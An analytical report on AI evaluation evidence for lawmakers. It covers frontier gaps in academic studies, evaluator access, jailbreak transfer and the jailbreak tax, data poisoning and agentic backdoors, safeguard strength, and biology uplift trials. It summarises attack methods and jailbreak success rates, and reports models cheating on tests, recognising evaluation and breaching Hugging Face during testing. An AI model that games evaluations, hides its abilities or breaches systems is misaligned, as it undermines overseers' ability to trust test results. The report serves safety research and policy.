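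Settings are the hardest part to assess because many papers leave them out. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Among papers that tested such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on, and 1.2% of the full texts reported every relevant setting. Someone reading the other papers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model or the way the researchers used it.

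Many papers also generalized far beyond what they had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. The odds of such a claim rose about 23% with each year of publication. This matters for legislation because lawmakers may repeat a paper's opening summary without its caveats, as the senators did with the MIT exercise.

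Fewer papers had several of these problems at once. Among 8,921 papers in fields where readers would expect a comparison with human performance, 8.9% tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, had inadequate elicitation or reported it inadequately, and drew a general conclusion about AI without making that comparison.

Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they found no statistically significant difference overall.

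### How small losses compound

Several minor weaknesses in a test could add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, including the model's tier, reasoning, tools and prompts. If a shortfall in each aspect leaves the model with 95% of its performance, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of its full-strength performance. If each shortfall leaves 90%, the model keeps only about 39%.

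Independence is a simplification, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, because the nine aspects affect one another. For example, extra reasoning time might partly make up for poor tools. At the extreme, if all nine shortcomings cost the model the same 5% of its successes, it would still keep 95%. The losses could also reinforce one another, for instance if a model without tools could not use extra time, and then less than 63% would remain.

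Gringras and Salahshoor also worked through an example with published results from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% with strong elicitation, and nine successive downgrades reduced this to an estimated 9.9%, about 12% of the original score. Only three of the nine steps used direct measurements on that test, and each of those also involved a change of model. They interpolated the other six from the nearest comparisons they could find. The example makes large combined losses plausible, but the 12% figure cannot be used to correct another study's results.

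### How far the audit supports the strict view

The audit covers medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a catch-all category, but does not single out misuse studies. Those studies may use models closer to or further from the frontier than the typical education study does. The audit is good evidence that academic work on AI often lags behind the frontier, but a lawmaker would still have to check which model a particular misuse demonstration used.

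Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies on newer models. They write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A finding about GPT-4 may hold for a current model, but only a new test would show whether it does.

The index also measures general ability, not safeguards, so a 10-point gap doesn't show whether an old jailbreak still works. It isn't suited to specialised systems either. Epoch warns that a narrow model can score poorly despite being very capable in its own field, so a low score for a program like MegaSyn would not make the 2022 chemistry experiment less relevant.

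The data also have weaknesses. The search found only about 60% of the eligible papers in two closely related research topics, though the papers it missed appeared to be no closer to the frontier. An AI model extracted the information, and two people checked a sample. They agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one, so Gringras and Salahshoor replaced human judgement with a fixed rule that selects the highest-scoring model. The median gap stayed above zero under every alternative definition they tried.

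Their own recommendations are milder than the strict view. They propose a reporting checklist and ask readers to limit each claim to the model and settings tested. A study that met those conditions could inform policy even if it tested an older model.

### Who can run a full-strength test

The main objection to the strict view is that outsiders often lack the access needed to meet its standard, so most of the evidence would come from companies with a financial interest in the result. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that without grants that cover access, AI research could come to represent a few wealthy laboratories with close industry ties, while independent groups test whichever older models they can use for free.

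Developers can also choose which configuration to report. Charnock and colleagues point to cases in which developers published results only with safeguards on. These results can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone later found a jailbreak. Since even an honest developer's test sets only a lower bound, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish their elicitation conditions with the result, so that others know what nobody has tried. It also recommends elicitation testing of open-weight models before release.

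Defenders of the strict standard reply that independent bodies can do the testing, and government institutes are the best example. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It sometimes gets access to models before release, or to versions with different safeguards from the public ones. In 2026, Anthropic gave it two versions of Mythos Preview to test.

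Yet even AISI doesn't always meet the strict standard. It acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do because it often can't train them further, doesn't use as much computing power as it could and doesn't always build custom software for them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also leaves out the names of the models and companies, so it can inform lawmakers about trends but can't help them decide whether a particular product needs stronger safeguards. Other AISI work, by McFadyen and colleagues, does name the models. AISI also depends on companies for access, and Anthropic reportedly did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

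Private evaluators have similar problems. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers got days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side".

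The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with two Claude models released in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A drawback of longer access is that the developer may change the model during those 20 days and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

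The code also requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- For minor updates, evaluators would be able to query the model and would receive basic information about it.
- For models with significantly greater abilities, they would also see some of the model's internal values and be able to train it further.
- For the largest advances, or where a release decision depends on the results, they would have full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

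Developers worry that giving evaluators deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and using confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, as other industries do. They add that better access would help evaluators avoid overstating a danger, which gives developers a reason to provide it.

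Money is another obstacle. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access to frontier models, but they do not estimate how much this would narrow the gap. OpenAI's offer of free access for academics could also help. Even with both measures, researchers might still lack a version without safeguards, permission to attack the system or enough computing power for long tasks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a request for a harder security test would have required buying details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. AISI is trying to predict the results of high-budget runs from cheaper ones, which could help groups with less money if it works.

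Even with full access, strong tests could be misleading or dangerous. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them, so even a well-funded test could misrepresent how a model behaves in use. Axios also reported that OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing that same month.

Before lawmakers take reassurance from a test that found no dangerous abilities, they should ask how much time, computing power and access the testers had.

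Outsiders can avoid many of these obstacles by testing the best open-weight models, which they can configure as they like. AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to eight months behind the closed ones in 2025. A well-funded university group could therefore run a strong test of ability on a fairly recent model without asking a company's permission. The group would still have to test a closed product to learn how well that product's safeguards work.

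## Whether attacks on small models carry over to large, guarded ones

Some people treat a weak model's flaws as an early warning about stronger models, while others assume nothing until someone has tried the same attack on a current system. Which approach is better depends on what is being predicted. In a 2026 experiment, a jailbreak developed on a small model had no clear effect on two frontier models. But when a jailbreak does work, a large model keeps more of its ability than a small one, so tests on small models understate how much help an attacker would get. In experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, corrupting the training data worked about as well on larger models as on smaller ones, or better.

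### Jailbreaks developed on one model and tried on another

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that jailbreaks they had developed on small open-weight models also drew harmful answers from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Success varied a great deal between the chatbots, and Claude was by far the most resistant. The finding became widely known that year, but it is now mainly of historical interest because companies have since replaced those models and several have added filters that check requests and answers.

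In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used only Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to produce a single image meant to make any model that accepts pictures comply with harmful requests. They then counted other models' unsafe answers with and without the image.

| Models tested | Unsafe answers without the image | Unsafe answers with the image |
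|---|---|---|
| Five other open-weight models (average) | 41% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The image worked well on the other open models and less well on the companies' small, cheap models. It had no clear effect on the two frontier models. The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests. If so, GPT-5 gave one more unsafe answer with the image than without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave five fewer. Chance could easily explain both differences, so the drop doesn't prove that the image made Claude's answers safer.

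Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests when they tested commercial models, partly so that the companies would not block them. This omission may be why both frontier models gave unsafe answers to roughly a quarter of the requests without any attack. Because of it, the results also provide little evidence about requests for help with weapons, which companies guard against more heavily.

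Cui and colleagues attribute the image's failure on the frontier models to size, estimating that those models are at least ten times larger than Qwen2-VL. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, but tests within the Qwen family support this explanation. Attacks generally transferred better when the team developed them on a larger model or aimed them at a smaller one. If size is the main obstacle, attackers could overcome much of it by starting from a stronger open model. Open models are not far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on computer security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

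However, the frontier models also had different safety training and possibly different filters, and a test of two models can't separate these causes. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted the attacks (R² = 0.097), which gives some reason to doubt that size is the only cause. Competitors did not necessarily develop those attacks on smaller models, so this is only indirect evidence about transfer. But if safeguards were the main obstacle, a stronger starting model would help attackers much less.

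A high success rate on the model where researchers developed an attack is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Cui and colleagues also ran an older image attack for comparison, which got unsafe answers to 98% of requests from Qwen2-VL itself. On an earlier Qwen model, it got unsafe answers to only 0.6% of requests, compared with 23% with no attack. Across the five other open models, the rate was 20% with the older attack, about half the rate without it.

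Zou and colleagues used text and Cui and colleagues used images, so the difference between their results doesn't reliably measure how much harder transfer became between 2023 and 2026. Text attacks may still transfer more easily than image attacks. The September 2026 CyberScoop podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. This is evidence that transfer happens, but not of how often, and it may concern older systems.

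Researchers can often find out whether a particular jailbreak carries over by running it on the current product. This takes much less work than fully testing what the product can do, although the provider's terms of use may forbid it. Without such a check, a jailbreak's success on a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that it would work on a frontier product.

### What counts as a successful attack

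Success rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. Wan and colleagues reviewed red-teaming papers and found that some researchers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. An attack then counts as successful even if the model rambles, changes the subject or gives useless generalities.

StrongREJECT, a scoring method published in 2024, corrects for this. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is. Suppose an attacker sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 40, gives 30 answers with no relevant content, which score 0, and gives 20 answers that score 0.5 and 10 that score 1. If every answer except a refusal counts as a success, the success rate is 60%. The average StrongREJECT score is 0.20, because the 20 partial answers and the 10 complete ones each add 10 points out of a possible 100.

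Researchers who applied StrongREJECT to published attacks found that many were less effective than they had seemed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that these attacks often obtained answers that looked compliant but were worse than the model's answers to harmless requests.

The choice of measure matters even when the criterion for success is fairly strict. Cui and colleagues scored the same attack twice, first with an automated judge that was supposed to reject vague answers and then with StrongREJECT.

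| Open-weight model | Success rate | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 93% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2-VL (used to develop the image) | 73% | 0.45 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 72% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36% | 0.27 |
| GLM-4.1V | 30% | 0.19 |

If the answers that the judge rejected scored close to zero, the "successful" ones averaged between about 0.6 and 0.85. The ranking of the first two Qwen models also reverses. Their attack success rates are almost equal, but Qwen-VL-Chat gave the attacker noticeably better answers.

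StrongREJECT has a weakness too, because an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which many jailbroken answers contained invented information and posed no real threat. An invented detail may not matter in a scam email, but it will make a laboratory procedure fail. Researchers testing for technical misuse therefore also need questions with known answers.

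Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easily people can use it. The proposal resembles CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. A jailbreak that only stops a model from refusing would presumably get a low grade for capability.

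### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model less capable, and researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2025 study of eight attacks, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, in which the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% depending on the attack. If jailbreaks made frontier models much less capable, the attacks would do less damage than their success rates suggest.

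Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the tax on five Claude models. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The loss is the share of the model's normal score that disappears:

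loss = 1 − (score with the jailbreak ÷ score without it)

A model that normally scores 80% and drops to 60% under a jailbreak has lost a quarter of its score.

The averages in the next table are based on the scores Zhu and colleagues published for each set of questions. The last column averages the five losses, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the two average scores.

| Model | Score without a jailbreak | Average score with one | Average loss |
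|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 84% | 76% | 7.7% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, lost a third of its score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about a thirteenth. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions. More than half of Opus 4.6's average loss came from the set on planning DNA cloning experiments, where its score fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four, it lost 3.5% on average.

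The multiple-choice format probably makes the small model look better than it was, because random guessing on a four-option test still gets about 25% of answers right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions in this format, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, which means it lost 39% of its score. Subtracting 25 points from both scores raises that loss to 64%. The same correction raises the loss of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort only from about 6% to 8%.

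A researcher who measured the tax on a small model and applied it to a large one would therefore underestimate the harm. Suppose 80% of a strong model's answers would be useful to an attacker without safeguards. After a jailbreak, about 54% would still be useful if the model lost as much as Haiku did, and about 74% if it lost as much as Opus did. The error could be larger for the 7-billion-parameter models used in much academic work, because Haiku 4.5 is considerably stronger than they are.

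Tests on small models can also miss attacks that work only on stronger ones. Opus 4.5 could interpret several disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. A tester with access only to Haiku might have dismissed these jailbreaks as harmless.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current filters, so the average loss of ability includes many attacks that would fail in practice. One jailbreak, derived from 2023 work by Zou and colleagues, barely reduced the Claude models' ability, but the filters appear to have stopped it nearly every time. The strongest attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters, depending on the model, and reduced the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model significantly less capable. Their conclusion is more credible because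 Anthropic has no obvious interest in exaggerating this weakness in its own product.

The result may not extend to longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues had to adapt jailbreaks meant for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might lose less performance. They ran this test on only one model, so nobody knows whether larger models also keep more of their ability on long tasks.

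All five models came from one company, and the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but they did not test any.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, they plant documents in the model's training data so that a particular phrase later triggers unwanted behaviour. Companies collect much of this data from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

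Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they learn from more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.

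The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 planted documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models but only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

In this case, experiments on a small model would have correctly predicted the result on one about 22 times larger. But the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, 31 times as many, so extending the result to it requires a bigger jump than the one from the smallest model tested to the largest. Because the results were consistent, it is reasonable to expect much the same from a model two or three times larger than the largest one tested. For frontier models, the finding is a hypothesis worth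 testing. Anthropic also considers it unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

Gibberish is also a nuisance rather than a danger, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant. Souly and colleagues came closer to misuse when they further trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when the trigger appeared and refuse them otherwise. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, these tests varied the amount of data, not the size of the model.

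It was also unclear whether a planted behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. When Souly and colleagues continued training one poisoned model on clean data, the effect gradually weakened. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put models through a fuller version of this later training and found that a much more harmful behaviour could survive it, as the poisoned models became agents that could run an attacker's command on the user's computer.

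Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 chances per test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. With the more effective type of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for a model with 600 million parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. With the other type, the rates were much lower but also rose with size, from 2% to 4% to 10.5%. For this attack, a test on the smallest model would have seriously understated the danger to the largest.

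The experiment still doesn't reach frontier scale, since its largest model was less than a third the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues trained. It also doesn't test whether more clean data dilutes the poison, because all three models learned from the same amount of clean data. Most of the results came from using about 100 million tokens of planted text, roughly 240 times the amount in 250 of the earlier documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier amount, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still succeeded occasionally.

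Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to an attack. An attacker also has to get the documents into a company's training set, which may be harder than writing them. These small-model experiments could support a rule requiring developers to screen their training data more strongly than a single jailbroken model could support a rule about jailbreaks, because researchers have at least measured how poisoning works as models get larger.

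### How much safeguards have improved

Safeguards vary the most from one system to another. When AISI compared two systems' safeguards against biological misuse, experts took about 40 times as long to defeat the later system's. They had to develop a new jailbreak for it, whereas for the earlier system they only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

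This increase makes old jailbreaks poor evidence about the best-protected systems. But it comes from two unnamed systems in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, so it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend. Some of the difference may reflect how much each developer spent on safeguards rather than when the systems were released. Outside biology, AISI has often found jailbreaks much more easily, and basic ones that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems.

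In every system it had tested by late 2025, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different malicious requests. The answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues later measured on Claude. A demonstration on an old model may therefore correctly indicate that a determined expert can defeat a newer model's protections, but give a badly wrong estimate of the effort required.

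Tests from 2026 show how much this effort varies among current models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four frontier models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but put the cost for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each. It tested all four under the same conditions, so differences in testing method do not explain the gap. A lawmaker who saw only the Grok result would underestimate what developers can achieve, while the Claude result alone would make their usual safeguards look stronger than they are.

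In November 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini's figure was 6.2%. These rates are low, but at the chemical weapons rates, 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, unless the developer closed the account first.

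A more capable model can be easier to attack. AISI gives the example of a filter that relies on a weaker model than the one it guards. The stronger model may understand a disguised request that the weaker one cannot. Tests on a small model would not reveal this weakness if that model couldn't understand the request either.

Safeguard results from small models generally don't carry over to large ones. Open-weight models are the main exception, because users can remove their safeguards whatever the model's size. AISI's experts defeated these safeguards about as quickly as those on poorly protected closed systems.

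## Whether success on written tasks predicts success in the real world

A jailbreak that works on a frontier model gives an attacker only text, which someone still has to act on. Sending a scam email takes almost no effort, but carrying out a plan for a biological weapon takes a great deal. Researchers have tested how much a model's answers help people in practice, most thoroughly in biology, where they have run controlled trials both at the computer and in the laboratory.

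Lawmakers have mostly heard about written tests, such as the virology test on which AI models outperformed experts. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts in early 2025, according to METR, but nobody had yet established whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

### Written plans in early 2024

Two early trials compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Both tested models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

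In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND asked 36 people in teams of three to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model did slightly worse and teams with the other did slightly better. The models kept their usual safeguards, and their refusals hindered the participants.

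OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, involved 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the experts with access had a research version that would answer sensitive questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

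Both trials had low statistical power, meaning that a real effect had to be large for them to detect it reliably. By a standard calculation, OpenAI's groups of 25 gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. RAND compared whole teams, with about four for each kind of access, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations. The trials are reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform people's written plans, but either trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

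### A large gain at the computer

Two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a clear effect from access to AI. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to design problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, had either AI or only the internet throughout. Those with AI could choose among several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

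After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that interval is for an odds ratio, so the 4.16 is best read as a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy, which are 1 to 19, by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, consistent with the reported figure.

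On some benchmarks, the novices with AI also beat experts who had the internet but no AI. They scored 41% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31% for the experts and 10% for novices without AI. On the virology test that o3 had done well on, the same three groups scored 28%, 22% and 5%. In molecular biology, the experts beat the novices with AI, by 33% to 25%. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

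AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to find the paper. If so, AI may have helped on other tasks partly by making information easier to find. However, the result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

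The study is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 helped novices answer difficult biology questions. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge" that has held back biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A study done entirely on computers can't measure how much of it someone has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory remains an open question.

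### No significant gain in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

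An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters, so the result does not depend on how well the filters worked. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could repeat a task as often as they liked. Researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

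The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

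| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of the four tasks after the warm-up, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (80% versus 63%). That comparison is somewhat less reliable than the one between the full groups, because people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out.

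Zhang et al. and Hong et al. both tested novices using models from mid-2025, so newer technology can't explain why AI helped so much more in the online study than in the laboratory trial. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two papers as complementary. The most natural explanation is that answering questions about laboratory work is a different task from doing it. Lawmakers would be wrong to read the fourfold gain in the online study as a measure of how many more people could make a virus. But the laboratory trial was also less likely to detect an effect, which could account for part of the difference.

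### What nine completions can and can't show

Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks. If one more person in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group had succeeded, the AI group would have done better.

The risk ratio, which is the AI group's completion rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

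The team chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have missed an increase that matters for security. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

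Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The main result counts someone who mastered cell culture but failed at cloning as a failure, whereas the pooled model uses both outcomes. In this model, AI makes success at a "typical" task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

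This estimate is more precise than the main result but is weaker evidence of an effect. The team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and researchers who choose an analysis at that stage can unintentionally pick a favourable one. The estimate also relies on assumptions about how similar AI's effects are across tasks. Its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimate is for a typical task, and the tasks include easy ones such as pipetting. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

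The clearest signs that AI helped come from partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. However, the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. A group that starts more tasks will therefore tend to lead at most of the steps that follow. Still, people who get further in eight weeks might finish with more time, which matters if an attacker has no deadline.

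### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial that had the opposite statistical problem. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government weapons and research laboratory, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

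Three of the five AI users completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five internet users. After a second attempt, four AI users and three internet users had completed it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three AI users and two internet users. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still lead by at least four to three half the time by chance.

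Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices could do on their own. The internet group did well enough to leave little room for improvement, and Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that few or no people can complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows the risk of choosing such hard tasks. If AI users rarely finish them either, researchers need a very large sample to detect a difference.

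They also argue that trials like this should concentrate on observing how people use AI. Their preliminary tests revealed two problems that a written exam would be unlikely to reveal. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

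### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the Active Site result as proof that tacit knowledge protects society from AI-assisted novices. If so, better models might not change much, since a chatbot can't practise for its user. Others thought mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked closely at molecular cloning, the one task at which the AI group did worse. Before doing any manual work, participants had to select the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer.

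Sixty of the 77 AI users requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so poor manual skill was not the only obstacle.

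If the other 31 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 AI users would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it assumes that better advice will lead to more success in the laboratory.

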